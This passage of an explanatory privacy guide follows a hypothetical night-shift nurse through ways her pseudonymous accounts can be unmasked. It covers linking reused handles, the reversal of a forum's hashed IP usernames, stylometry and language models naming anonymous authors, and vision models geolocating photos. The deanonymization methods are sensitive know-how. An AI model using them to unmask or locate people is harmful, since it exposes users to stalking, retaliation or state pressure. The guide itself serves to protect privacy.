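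Meta's reply is mostly about Muse's users, who decide what the agent can read and can tell it to forget something, although the original message may remain in the chat. People the agent only keeps notes on can do neither, and Krištopaitytė (2026) reports in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that they cannot opt out. If Joanne's sister connects her email to Muse, the agent may start a page on Joanne, without Joanne's knowledge, that mentions her night shifts, her back and her former partner.

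The reports are based mainly on instructions, which show what Meta designed the agent to do, but not how accurate the notes are or whether any outsider has obtained them. A manager who searches for Joanne can't read her sister's Muse files. The immediate risk is that a thief who got into the sister's account might find, in one place, details that were once scattered over years of messages.

People give other AI tools information about third parties in a similar way. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models protect people other than the user, cites the case of a journalist who shared WhatsApp messages containing other people's information with a chatbot to get help with an article. It also cites a 2023 finding that GPT-4, now an old model, inappropriately released private information about 39% of the time.

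### Limiting what other people reveal

The simplest step on Facebook and Mastodon is to hide the list of friends or followers, which has its own setting. An observer who already suspects that Joanne works at the hospital can still look for her in her colleagues' public lists.

Facebook and Instagram also let users review tags before the tagged posts appear on their profile. Rejecting a tag doesn't delete the photograph from the friend's account or change the caption. If the caption names Joanne, she has to ask the friend to edit it.

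When a protected user turns off contact syncing on her phone, she mainly protects the people in her address book. She should also delete any contacts she has already uploaded. To protect herself, she needs her friends to do the same. But she can turn off the X settings that let people find her account by email address or phone number.

Jurgens and colleagues also simulated a more elaborate defence, in which users attract new contacts whose messages give a misleading impression. A user with full knowledge of the program's features could bring its guesses of gender, religion and extroversion close to chance by adding 25% more contacts. A user without that knowledge had to add about 80% more to do the same for gender. The simulation also assumed that strangers would write to a woman exactly as they had written to a man, which makes it of little practical use.

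Asking relatives and close friends for help is more realistic, provided the request is specific. Often only one or two people have published a particular fact, and the clue can disappear if they remove it. Joanne could ask her sister to take the date and surname off the wedding album, and her colleagues not to mention shifts when they write to her handle. If any of them use Muse, she could ask them to have it forget what they have told it about her health. Asking everyone to post less would do little to prevent trait inference, because a few talkative friends reveal enough for it to work.

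A protected user can't control address books that friends have already uploaded, old photographs on accounts whose owners no longer respond, or the platform's record of who follows whom. People also tend to resemble their friends, so even if her friends and relatives all agreed to say nothing about her, their public profiles would still suggest roughly where she lives and how old she is.

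## Choosing a pseudonym and keeping it separate

A pseudonym keeps an account from turning up in a search for its owner's real name. If Joanne opens a separate public account under a pseudonym to complain about the hospital, her manager won't find it by typing her full name into a search engine, nor will an aunt who looks for her by name on every network. To link the account to Joanne, they would have to start from the account itself and suspect that it is hers.

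A pseudonym only works while nobody can connect it to the user, because one link exposes every post they have written under it. That link can come from the handle, the picture, the sign-up details or the accounts they follow, even if nobody reads a post.

### Nicknames, lasting pseudonyms and throwaways

| Kind of name | Who can still recognize the user | What one link exposes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
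| Nickname known to friends | Friends, and any colleague who has heard the nickname | Everything on the account | Hides the user only from strangers |
| Lasting pseudonym | Nobody at first, but every post adds clues | Years of posts | Needs constant care |
| Throwaway account | Nobody, unless the few posts are revealing | A few posts | New readers have little reason to trust it |

A nickname suits someone who wants friends, but not strangers, to be able to find her holiday photographs. It would be a poor choice for Joanne's complaints, because her colleagues know her nickname.

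A lasting pseudonym lets Joanne build a reputation. A journalist is more likely to believe an account that has described the same ward for two years than one that was created yesterday. A throwaway account is better for a single sensitive question, such as how to report a dangerous colleague. She should then abandon it, because if she keeps using it, she will have a lasting pseudonym whose name she didn't choose carefully.

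### Real-name rules and identity checks

Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* requires each person on Facebook to have one account under the name they use in everyday life. This need not be their legal name, so a nickname that everyone uses is acceptable, but Meta doesn't allow a name chosen to keep colleagues from recognizing the user. Users can also add a nickname or maiden name, but only alongside their everyday name.

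 Additional Profiles, which Facebook offers for other sides of a person's life, belong to the same account, so Meta knows who owns them.

A 2024 version of Meta's policy applied the real-name rule only to Facebook and Messenger, so Instagram users could choose a pseudonym. X, Reddit, Bluesky and most Mastodon servers also accept any name that doesn't impersonate someone else, and people can open throwaway accounts there. LinkedIn requires real names.

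If Meta doubts a name on Facebook, it may restrict or disable the account and ask for proof. Meta accepts a passport, driving licence or other document that shows the name with either a photograph or a date of birth. It rejects edited images, but before photographing the document, users may cover details Meta doesn't need.

Platforms without a real-name rule can still learn a user's legal name when the user verifies their age, pays for something or recovers an account. Privacy Guides' *Real-Name Policies* (2025) warns that a leak of such records can publicly and permanently tie the account to that person. Joanne would therefore be safer not paying for extra features on her pseudonymous account, or at least not using a card in her own name.

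### Reused and similar handles

People often reuse a handle because it is easy to remember. If Joanne was "joruns86" on her running forum and picks the same handle for the nursing account, anyone can find both with one search.

The rarer a handle is, the stronger the evidence that two accounts using it belong to the same person. In *How Unique and Traceable are Usernames?*, Perito, Castelluccia and colleagues (2011) measured this rarity in bits of "surprisal", defined as −log₂ P, where P is the probability that a person picks a certain handle. Each additional bit halves the number of people likely to have chosen it. To estimate P for handles they had never seen, the researchers trained a program on about 10 million Google and eBay usernames. It learned how likely each character was to follow the ones before it, for example that "sara" would probably be followed by "h".

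In a population of W people, the chance that two accounts with the same handle belong to the same person is 1 / ((W − 1)P + 1), where P is the probability that a person chooses that handle. For a billion people, this gives about 0.1% for a handle with 20 bits of information, 52% for 30 bits and 97% for 35 bits. The Google and eBay usernames averaged more than 35 bits. In every collection the researchers examined, at least three quarters of the handles had 30 bits or more.

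Small changes to a handle provide little protection. Perito and colleagues took 10,000 pairs of different usernames that people had listed on their own Google profiles. The two names in a pair were 4.2 single-character changes apart on average, compared with 12 for random pairs. The researchers then mixed these pairs with unrelated usernames and had a program match them again, based on how rare the shared part was and how likely people were to make the change. Both "vonneumann" and "jvonneumann" and "alice" and "malice" differ by one letter, but only the first pair is convincing. The program found 71% of the true pairs with high precision.

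People who list their accounts publicly probably care less about separating them than Joanne does, so the 71% is likely too high for careful users. The method fails completely if her new handle is unrelated to her old ones. The new handle should also contain no part of her name. Among 2.6 million Google users, 70% had a username that included their first or last name, although Google encouraged this by suggesting such usernames. Many people added two or four digits, which the researchers thought were often a birth year or date.

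### Pictures, contact details and follows

A reverse image search finds other copies of a picture, so a photograph from Joanne's old profile can lead to her name. Cropping it may not help. A new photograph of her face is also risky, because some search engines match faces across different pictures. A drawing or a photograph of an object avoids both problems if she has never posted that image elsewhere.

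A shared email address or phone number links the accounts in the platform's records and sometimes lets other people connect them too. If Joanne signs up with her usual number, a colleague who has synced his address book may see the nursing account as a suggested contact. Data breaches can make the same link public. One of the username collections that Perito and colleagues used came from a list published in 2007, probably by hackers, that contained the usernames, email addresses and passwords of almost 79,000 accounts on Finnish forums. Anyone with such a list can look up an email address and find the username that goes with it.

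The accounts Joanne follows can also identify her. Suppose her nursing account follows her sister, who has 200 followers, and a colleague, who has 150. Perhaps only three people follow both under their own names, including Joanne. Researchers had automated a similar comparison by 2011. Perito and colleagues report that these researchers identified people in a network without names by comparing its pattern of friendships with that of another network the same people belonged to.

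Timing is a weaker link between accounts. *Batching of Tasks by Users of Pseudonymous Forums* (2022) describes how scientific reviewers tend to comment on several papers in one sitting. Someone who knows who reviewed one paper can look for comments posted at about the same time on another. If both of Joanne's accounts become active within minutes of each other after every night shift, an observer who already suspects that she runs both will have more reason to think so.

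### The Economics Job Market Rumors case

A flaw in a site can expose even a careful user. Economics Job Market Rumors is a forum where economists discuss jobs and colleagues, often abusively. Most people posted without an account, and the site gave them a different four-character username, such as 270b, for each topic, so readers could not link a person's posts across topics.

The site computed these usernames from the poster's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Ederer, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jensen explain in *Anonymity and Identity Online* (2024) how they guessed the formula. The site combined the IP address with an identifier for the topic, put the result through a hash function and kept four characters of the output. A hash function turns any input into a number that is hard to turn back into the input.

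But the site used a type of IP address with only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can try them all. The researchers computed almost 9 quadrillion hashes and recorded which addresses would have produced each username. Four such characters allow only 65,536 different usernames, so each username still matched about 65,536 possible addresses.

The researchers narrowed down the possible addresses by comparing topics. A wrong address has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of fitting a username in another topic, so among 1,000 posts in other topics it would fit about 0.015 on average. The right address fits every post made from it. With billions of addresses to test, some wrong ones will fit several posts by luck, so the researchers accepted an address only if the chance of such a coincidence was about 1 in 100 billion.

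The researchers recovered 47,630 IP addresses, which accounted for 66.1% of about 7 million posts over 12 years. As a check, they looked for posts assigned to addresses that should never appear on the public internet and found none. The forum's administrator had once offered a million dollars to anyone who could guess his IP address, and the researchers published the one he had almost certainly used.

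An IP address does not necessarily identify one person, because many people can share an address and a user's address can change. Ederer and colleagues did not name anyone, but they noted that linking several posts to one address could sometimes identify an individual. About 15% of the posts came from university networks, where an address may narrow the author down to one institution.

The site changed its formula the day after the researchers released their abstract in May 2023, but this did not protect posts already online. Users could not have spotted the flaw. Anyone who had connected through a VPN, which relays traffic under its own IP address, would have exposed only that address.

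### What a writing style consists of

Even if Joanne avoids all these links, she may write in much the same way on both accounts. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, relies on habits that writers rarely notice, such as preferring "since" to "because". Each habit reveals very little, but hundreds of them together can distinguish one author from thousands of others.

*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists typical measurements of writing style, including average word and sentence length, the share of words that occur only once, the amount of punctuation, and the number of common words such as "the" and "is". Zhang and Zhang also had a language model describe the tone, for example as formal or sarcastic.

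The best-known large test predates such models. In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tried to recognize authors among 100,000 blogs, while earlier work had covered about 300 authors. According to a blog post about the study, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), the researchers removed three posts from a blog and measured about 1,200 features that had little to do with the topic. A program then ranked all the blogs by how well they matched the removed posts.

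The program ranked the right blog first in 20% of cases and among the top 20 in 35%. A random guess would have been right once in 100,000 tries. When the program answered only if it was confident, over 80% of its answers were correct, and it still identified 10% of all authors.

In a harder test, closer to Joanne's situation, the researchers found about 2,000 pairs of blogs by the same author and used one blog in each pair to look for the other. Accuracy fell to about 12%, because people write differently about different subjects, such as politics and cookery. For the same reason, a nurse's accounts are harder to link if she complains about staffing on one and discusses running shoes on the other.

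### How well language models recognize authors

Language models can compare the style of a text with samples by a suspected author, or recognize the style of an author whose writing was in their training data.

Comparing writing styles works best with a lot of text. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small model on the works of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others, but it was trained on whole books, which is far more text than most people post.

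Zhang and Zhang gave GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, news articles, half of them by one journalist. They scored its answers with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1 and was about 0.5 for near-random answers in this test. With 10 samples of the journalist's work, their best method scored at most 0.67. With 500, it reached 0.83, though more than about 300 samples added little. When no suspect was given and the program had to search a prepared database of authors, it ranked the right one first only 7.8% of the time.

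Joanne's manager may have hundreds of her emails, so he could attempt the first kind of comparison. These results may understate what he could do with ordinary writing and a current model, because news articles all sound rather alike and GPT-4.1 is now an old model.

AI models have quickly become better at recognizing writers from memory. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, other writing samples or list of candidates. The texts included 1,258 recent Reddit comments of at least 200 words. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right username for 31% of these comments. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so for 17%.

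The results depended heavily on how much the user had already posted in the same Reddit community over a year.

| Posts and comments in the community | Comments Fable 5.2 attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 1–50 | 13% |
| 51–200 | 33% |
| 201–500 | 54% |
| More than 500 | 69% |

Accuracy also varied by community. Fable 5.2 was correct on 79% of comments in a community about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest this may be because AI companies train their models on more of the programming discussions.

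The attack therefore needs both the 200 words the attacker supplies and a model that has seen a lot of the author's earlier writing. Longer texts are easier to attribute, at least for fiction. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, although each group contained only about 30 stories.

Fable 5.2 failed to name the right user for most Reddit comments, but its stated confidence was a good indication of whether it was right. Across Reddit comments, stories, scientific papers and published peer reviews, its answers were correct 87% of the time when it reported a confidence of at least 25%. Only 0.3% of all its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more. A weaker model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reported an average confidence of 43% but was right 5% of the time, so someone who trusts its answers will usually accuse the wrong person.

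The models' explanations cited the content of the texts, such as specialist knowledge, as well as style, so these results don't measure style alone. Most of the writers had also posted in the same community before, which made them easier to recognize than someone using a new account to write about a different subject. The models named usernames, and a username leads to a legal name only if something else connects the two.

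For Joanne, the main danger is an old account with thousands of public posts, especially if it carries her name. If she has published little, there is almost nothing for a model to have memorized. At ordinary settings, Fable 5.2 never identified who wrote a comment when the writer was a user it had labeled unfamiliar. When the researchers let it reason for as long as possible, it identified the writers of 8% of these comments.

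A list of suspects makes it easier to identify an anonymous writer. Desai and colleagues also tested unpublished reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Fable 5.2 named 55% of the reviewers without help and 76% when given a list of 3,672 names. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that a model narrowed five possible authors of a scientific text to about two, but the true author was among those two only about 53% of the time, compared with 40% for two picked at random.

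### Whether rewriting hides a style

Having a model rewrite a text hides some of its style, but not reliably. Desai and colleagues used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to make authors' styles harder to identify without changing the meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy at identifying authors fell from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit comments and from about 41% to 15% on private peer reviews. The rewriting did little to protect well-known writers. Of 34 stories by authors very familiar to Opus 5.5, it correctly attributed 32 before the rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. The researchers didn't test the stronger Fable 5.2 on the rewritten texts.

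Specific instructions disguise an author's writing style better than a general request to paraphrase. Zhang and Zhang had their program list the features that had identified an author, then told a model to change those. This cut the program's F1 score from 0.83 to 0.56, close to guessing, while plain paraphrasing only cut it to 0.76. But they tested the rewritten texts against their own program, and a different program might rely on features the rewriting didn't change.

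A 2012 blog post on the Narayanan study reported that changing one's writing style by hand seemed to be enough to defeat the study's methods. This may no longer hold, because current models also use the content, which stays the same when only the style changes.

Rewriting posts with a chatbot also has drawbacks. Current models are good at spotting AI-written prose, so readers may distrust an account that sounds like a chatbot. If Joanne pastes her drafts into a chatbot under her own name, the company that runs it also has a record connecting her to the posts. She could use a model that runs on her own computer, or rewrite the posts herself with shorter sentences and without her favourite phrases.

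### What the platform knows and may have to disclose

A platform has the sign-up details and connection logs for a pseudonymous account, so it doesn't need to analyze writing style to identify the owner. An internet provider may be able to match an IP address in those logs to a customer, and a government agency can demand the records.

In September 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) demanded that Meta identify whoever ran the Montco Community Watch accounts on Facebook and Instagram. The accounts posted sightings of immigration agents in Montgomery County, Pennsylvania, to roughly 10,000 followers. IBTimes UK's *DHS Sends Subpoenas to Google, Meta, Reddit, and Discord* reports that the agency relied on a customs law about merchandise. The demands were administrative summonses, which an agency can issue without first asking a judge.

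Meta told the account holders 22 days later that it would hand over their details unless they showed within ten days that they were fighting the demand in court. One of them, under the name J. Doe, asked a federal court in October to block the summonses. Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and elsewhere represented Doe.

DHS withdrew both summonses on 16 January 2026, after the two sides had argued the case. It also agreed not to issue new ones about the accounts' past activity or similar future activity, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). DHS withdrew another demand to Meta about anonymous Instagram users, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *DHS Withdraws Subpoena Seeking to Unmask Instagram Users*.

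J. Doe stayed anonymous, but the agreement ended the case without a ruling on whether the summonses were lawful. The outcome depended on Meta's warning and on Doe finding lawyers within days. Joanne might miss such a warning if she ignores the email address she signed up with, so she should check it regularly. Because a platform can't disclose information it never collected, she should also give it as little as its rules allow.

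### Setting up a separate pseudonym

Joanne should complete these steps in order, before she publishes anything she wants to keep separate.

| Step | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| 1. Create an email address for this account only, without her usual address or number as a backup. | The password-reset page shows part of her usual address or number. |
| 2. Choose a handle unrelated to her name, birth year, hobbies and old handles. | A search for it, or for its most distinctive part, leads to one of her other accounts. |
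| 3. Sign up in a separate browser profile, through a VPN if the IP address matters, and refuse contact syncing. | The platform suggests her colleagues or relatives, or suggests the new account to them. |
| 4. Use a picture that she has never posted and that doesn't show her face. | A reverse image search finds it on a page connected to her. |
| 5. Follow accounts on the subject, but no relatives, close friends or small local groups. | Someone she knows appears in the list, or the list points to her town. |
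| 6. Keep the two accounts in separate apps or browser profiles, and post from them at different times. | A post or like appears on the wrong account, or both accounts are regularly active within minutes of each other. |
| 7. Give a current model a sample post and ask who wrote it. | The model names her or one of her old handles. |

For the last test, Joanne should use a model that has no access to her name or earlier chats. In an early run by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code quoted its user's email address when asked about a text the user had written. She can also ask the model separately how well it knows her old handle, since the researchers found that this predicts whether a model will recognize someone's writing. If the model doesn't recognize her writing, that is only mildly reassuring, because the next model may do better.

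If one of these signs appears after she has started posting, she should open a new account instead of renaming the old one. A renamed account keeps its posts and followers, so anyone who noted the old handle can use them to find it again.

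## Giving a vague location

Joanne's account is pseudonymous, but its profile still has a field for her location. On X, this field is optional and free-form, according to X's *How to change your country settings*. She can enter her town, region, country or a joke, or leave it blank. Either way, X works out a separate country setting for her from its own location data.

Naming her town would attract local readers, but her manager would also realize that the understaffed hospital is probably his. Naming only her region avoids this and still lets readers know roughly which health service she is complaining about. They learn less from a country and nothing from a joke or a blank, although her posts may soon reveal where she is.

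### What people write in the location field

Hecht, Hong and colleagues (2011), in *Tweets from Justin Bieber's Heart*, examined the location fields of 10,000 active Twitter users. Of these users, 66% had entered a real place, 18% had left the field blank, and 16% had written something that didn't identify a place, such as "Justin Biebers heart". Among users who gave a place in the United States, 64% named their city and 20% named only their state. Only nine of the 10,000 had entered an address.

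About 11.5% of the users had map coordinates in their location field, which some phone apps filled in automatically. Most of these coordinates had six decimal places, enough to specify a point to within a metre.

Software used to misread joke locations. When Hecht's team gave the entries that named no real place to a Yahoo tool that converts place names into coordinates, it returned a location for 82% of them and put "Middle Earth" in Texas. Language models can interpret such entries much better. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) used one to work out which country people claimed to live in from about 2.9 million profiles. A half-joke such as "kcmo--call da po po", which Hecht's team recognized as Kansas City, Missouri, therefore hides little today.

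Hecht and colleagues also tested whether tweets alone reveal where someone lives. They trained a simple program on tweets from users whose location they knew. It learned how often people in each place used each word, then chose the place that best fitted a new user's words. With equal numbers of users from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, the program picked the right country 72.7% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Among 18 American states, it picked the right one 30.3% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

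The improvement was smaller when the users were a random sample from the four countries. The program was right 88.9% of the time, but always guessing "United States" would have been right 82.1% of the time because most of the users were American. The researchers didn't have enough data to try cities. They also had to assume that people who hide their location write much like people who state it. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that even a program that only counts words can partly fill in a blank location field.

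### How much a region enlarges the crowd

A vague location helps by enlarging the anonymity set, the group of people who could be the account's owner. For example, a user who names a region of 5 million people instead of a town of 50,000 makes the set 100 times larger. But if the user's posts contain several independent clues, each true of 1 person in 20, just two of them would narrow the region to about 12,500 people, fewer than live in the town.

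| Clues in the posts | People who fit in the region | People who fit in the town |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000,000 | 50,000 |
| One | 250,000 | 2,500 |
| Two | 12,500 | 125 |
| Three | 625 | 6 |
| Four | 31 | 0.3 |

Three clues divide both numbers by 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000. With four clues, the user is probably the only person in the town who fits, but about 30 others in the region also fit. The vague location therefore helps hide the user, but about one and a half extra clues are enough to cancel its effect, since 20^1.54 is about 100.

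Real clues are rarely independent. Suppose 1 person in 20 works in health care and 1 in 20 works nights, but 1 in 4 health workers works nights. The two clues together then fit 1 person in 80, or 62,500 people in the region. If the clues were independent, they would fit 1 in 400, or 12,500 people. Related clues leave more possible people than the table suggests, so mentioning both hospital work and night shifts narrows the search for Joanne less than mentioning two unrelated facts would.

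Other combinations match fewer people. If 1 person in 20 is over 80 and 1 in 20 plays football every week, far fewer than 1 in 400 fit both descriptions. Local clues are worse, because one remark that gives away the town reduces 5 million people to 50,000. The table is therefore only a rough guide, and Joanne should worry most about unusual combinations and anything that points to a particular place.

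### Local words, events and weather

Hecht and colleagues found four kinds of words that revealed a user's location: nearby place names, sports, current events and regional slang. In their data, people from Colorado were 41 times as likely to use "elk" as the average for the other states. If all 18 states are equally likely at first, one use of the word raises the probability that the user is from Colorado from 5.6% to about 71%. One use of "crawfish" raises the probability of Louisiana to only 47%.

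An event can reveal more than a word because it happens in a particular place at a particular time. Hecht and colleagues suggested that a tweet about a flood could narrow a user's location to a very small area. Suppose the region of 5 million consists of 100 towns, and Joanne mentions a hailstorm that hit 10 of them and, a month later, a power cut that affected 10 of the 100 at random. On average, one town will fit both. An observer with weather records and local news could find it, even though she never named a place.

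Researchers who need to locate many users combine several of these sources. For a study of posts about homelessness, *Not in My Backyard* (2025) took X users' locations from their profiles where possible, then from places tagged or mentioned in their posts, and finally from their friends. This assigned a location to roughly 80% of users, although fewer than 1% of posts contained GPS coordinates. Some of the assigned locations may be wrong. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) lists a newer method, in which language models infer location from a post's text and pictures together, including road signs, shopfronts and terrain.

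### Posting times

Chuai and colleagues mention time zones and posting patterns among the evidence researchers use to estimate where an account is run from. Most people stop posting when they sleep. If an account is silent every day from 04:00 to 11:00 UTC, the world's reference time, and its owner sleeps from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m., the owner's time zone is five hours behind UTC.

A daily gap in posting that suggests UTC−5 fits both New York in winter and Lima, so it leaves a huge area. The change to summer time can narrow it down. In March, a New Yorker's silent hours move an hour earlier in UTC, while those of someone in Lima, where clocks don't change, stay the same.

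The method fails for people with unusual hours. Joanne often sleeps from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m., so an observer who assumes she sleeps at night might place her about ten time zones away until her days off show a different pattern. If she has given her region, knowing her time zone doesn't narrow down where she lives, but her unusual hours support the guess that she works nights.

### What models can tell from a photograph

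Phones can store GPS coordinates in a photo file. Social networks usually remove them from the copy that other users see, but they may remain if Joanne sends someone the original file. Removing the coordinates doesn't change what the picture shows.

For *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025), Grainge, Waheed and colleagues removed this hidden data from photos before testing 25 models that can interpret images. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 placed 61% of photos resembling social media posts within 1 km of where they were taken. About 85% of the photos in that collection contained text, which probably helped a lot. On random street scenes from around the world, GPT-4.1 got within 100 km only 11.6% of the time.

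Other results also depend heavily on the pictures. In *From Pixels to Places* (2025), half of the guesses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on one collection were within 4.2 km of the correct location. In *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 placed 37.8% of a standard set of 3,000 Flickr photos within 25 km.

Models are now much better than ordinary people at working out a location from street-level images. *GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested models and six volunteers in Google Street View, in and around 100 cities, and let them look around and move before guessing. Gemini 3.0 Flash named the right city 50.1% of the time, with a median error of 5 km. The volunteers, all beginner or intermediate players of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr, named the right city 7.1% of the time, with a median error of 996 km.

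The 5 km figure probably exaggerates the danger to Joanne, because nobody can move around inside a photo she posts. When Gemini 3.0 Flash had only four fixed views covering all directions, its median error rose to 118.5 km and its city accuracy fell to 39.5%. Its mean error was 1,447 km because some guesses were extremely far off.

The best human players still beat AI models at GeoGuessr. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 42 rounds from the game's world championship finals. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, earned an average score equivalent to an error of 207 km, against 70 km for the finalists. Each side had advantages in this comparison. The human figure uses the better of two players' guesses in each round, and the players could mark their guess on a map. But they had only one minute, while the models could take up to 40 steps.

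Many models in the test lost points because they gave no answer, so a low score doesn't always mean that a model can't recognize places. On another set of locations, GPT-5.2 scored poorly overall, but when it answered, its average score was higher than that of the newer GPT-5.4. If a chatbot tells Joanne that it can't locate her photo, it may be declining to guess.

Comparisons with specialized location software have also made general-purpose models look weaker than they are. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 56 to 98% of the test photos in common benchmarks came from photographers whose other pictures were in the reference data. Specialized programs could therefore do well partly by recognizing the photographer. When no photographer appeared in both the test photos and the reference data, two general-purpose models rose to the top of the rankings. This matters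 to Joanne because her manager is more likely to have a chatbot than specialized software.

These tests also mostly score one guess at a time, with no other information about the person. An observer who knows Joanne's region can discard any guess outside it, and can also compare the guesses for 30 of her photos. Wrong guesses will tend to scatter while correct ones will point to the same town, so even a model that usually fails on a single picture may succeed with a whole album.

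### Country labels on X

X partly overrides users' choice of location by showing one for public accounts even if they left the location field blank. In November 2025 it introduced a panel called "About this account", which anyone can open by clicking a public account's join date. The panel shows the country or broader region where X believes the account is based, using IP addresses collected over time. According to Social Media Today, users can choose to show a region such as South Asia instead of a country, but they can't turn the label off.

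The label had errors from the start. Fortune (2025) reports that it placed the American author Hank Green's account in Japan. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, blamed an old process for estimating locations. According to Axios (2025), X also removed information about where people had created their accounts, which Bier called "not 100%" for old accounts. He promised that the tool would be 99.99% accurate after an update, but Fortune (2025) noted that nobody outside the company could verify this.

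Travel or a VPN with a server in another country can make the label misleading. X tries to detect VPNs and may add a warning that the country or region might not be accurate. A VPN can hide Joanne's country, but the warning may make readers suspicious of her.

The main argument for the label is that people often lie about where they are. Huo (2025) describes how a researcher named Linvill looked up accounts that he had long suspected the Iranian government of running. The accounts posed as British citizens discussing Scottish independence, and one had the label "Connected via Iran Android App".

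Chuai and colleagues compared 4,100 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States but were labelled as being elsewhere with 4,100 whose label matched their claim. Before the change, the mismatched accounts had posted more scams and more about cryptocurrency. Afterwards, their activity fell by 13.1% relative to the others. It fell by 29.2% for accounts labelled as African and 24.4% for those labelled as Asian, but hardly at all for those labelled as European. The researchers took this difference as a sign of deliberate deception, since an American is more likely to have moved to Europe than to Africa or Asia.

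The case against X's country label is that some people have good reasons to hide their country. Human Rights Watch argues in *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) that the label endangers journalists and activists who have fled abroad, and that X published it without meaningful consent. X exempts some government accounts to protect officials from terrorism, but offers dissidents no such exemption. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that relocation, shared accounts and VPNs used for privacy can cause a mismatch. They found that activity fell by 26.3% among accounts with a VPN warning, but they can't tell how many of those accounts belonged to frightened people rather than fraudsters.

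The label reveals nothing new about Joanne if her profile already names a region within her country. It can do far more harm to an exile. If 2 million people post in the exile's language and only 2,000 of them live in the labelled country, the label makes the exile's anonymity set 1,000 times smaller. The label also lets people ignore whole countries. TechyGeeksHome's *Country Filter for X* (2026) presents a free browser extension that hides posts from any country its user selects.

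### Location labels on Chinese platforms

Chinese platforms show more detail. On 28 April 2022, the microblogging site Weibo began to label every post and comment with the user's province, or with the country for users abroad. Other major Chinese platforms soon followed. Users can't turn the label off, according to NextShark's *Weibo starts displaying users’ IP locations to discourage ‘bad behavior’*. Readers see the label next to each comment, whereas on X they have to open the user's profile to see a location.

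Weibo said the labels would discourage people from spreading disinformation or pretending to be involved in news events. As on X, a VPN can make the labels wrong. FairPlanet describes an account whose label changed from Taiwan to Hong Kong, then Japan, and finally the Chinese province of Zhejiang.

Yang and Xu (2025), in *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*, tracked comments on 165 government and media accounts before and after the change. Officials had hoped to deter hostile users abroad, but those users did not comment less. On posts about a particular province, however, comments from people elsewhere in China fell from an average of 6.10 to 0.42 per post. Regional insults increased, and the researchers concluded that people stayed away mainly because they feared abuse from other users.

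Other research on the Chinese labels is more favourable. Chuai and colleagues cite experiments on three platforms in which the labels reduced cyberbullying, because people cared more about the impression they made. Still, the Weibo results show that displaying even a user's province, which may have tens of millions of people, can expose them to hostility without identifying them.

### What to state, remove and delay

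Joanne should name her region in the location field or leave it blank, and check that no app has filled it in. On X, she can also have her account show a broader region instead of her country. Hackread's *How To Hide Your Location on X (Twitter) by Switching to Region* says the option is under "Privacy and safety", then "Your X activity" and "About your account".

Before Joanne posts a photo, she should turn off location access for her phone's camera or remove the coordinates from the file. She should then check the picture for road signs, shop names, bus numbers, uniforms and the view from a window. Cropping out a sign helps, but cropping the scenery may not. When Mao and colleagues cut every view to its top or bottom half, Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score. A close-up against a plain wall is safer than a cropped photo of the river path. Researchers are also developing software, such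 as *GeoCloak* (2026), that alters small background clues, but she shouldn't assume an altered picture will defeat every model.

She can test a photo by giving it to a current model in a new chat and asking for its best guess at the location, even if it isn't sure. The chat should not mention her region or contain any earlier photos. If the model names her town, she should not post the photo.

Delaying a post mainly protects her from someone who wants to find her now. If she waits until she is home to post about a concert, nobody can use the post to find her there. She should wait a few weeks before mentioning storms, power cuts or local news, and leave out the date, or not mention them at all. Scheduling posts for the same hour each day also hides when she sleeps, although her replies may still reveal it. But a delay can't hide a routine. If she runs along the river after every shift, her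 former partner can use a photo from one run to work out where to wait for her.

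## What ordinary posts reveal about their author

Suppose Joanne has a pseudonymous account with a random handle, a drawing as its profile picture and no location. Anyone can still read her posts, which contain clues to her job, age and health. Inferring such traits, called attribute inference, doesn't require a name, so it works as well on a pseudonymous account as on one under a real name. The resulting description may fit thousands of people.

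### One post, step by step

Joanne writes: "Fourth night in a row and handover ran late again. I still have the MP3 player that got me through finals the year the first iPhone came out, and it has more charge left than I do."

She has stated neither her job nor her age, but a reader can guess both by combining her words with general knowledge.

| Words in the post | Background knowledge | Guess | How the guess could be wrong |
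|---|---|---|---|
| "Fourth night in a row" | Hospitals, police forces and factories run night shifts | She works shifts | She has a new baby |
| "handover" | Nurses brief the next shift at a handover | She works in health care | Factory crews have handovers too |
| "finals the year the first iPhone came out" | The iPhone went on sale in 2007, and many students finish at 21 to 23 | She is about 40 to 42 in 2026 | She went to university at 30 |

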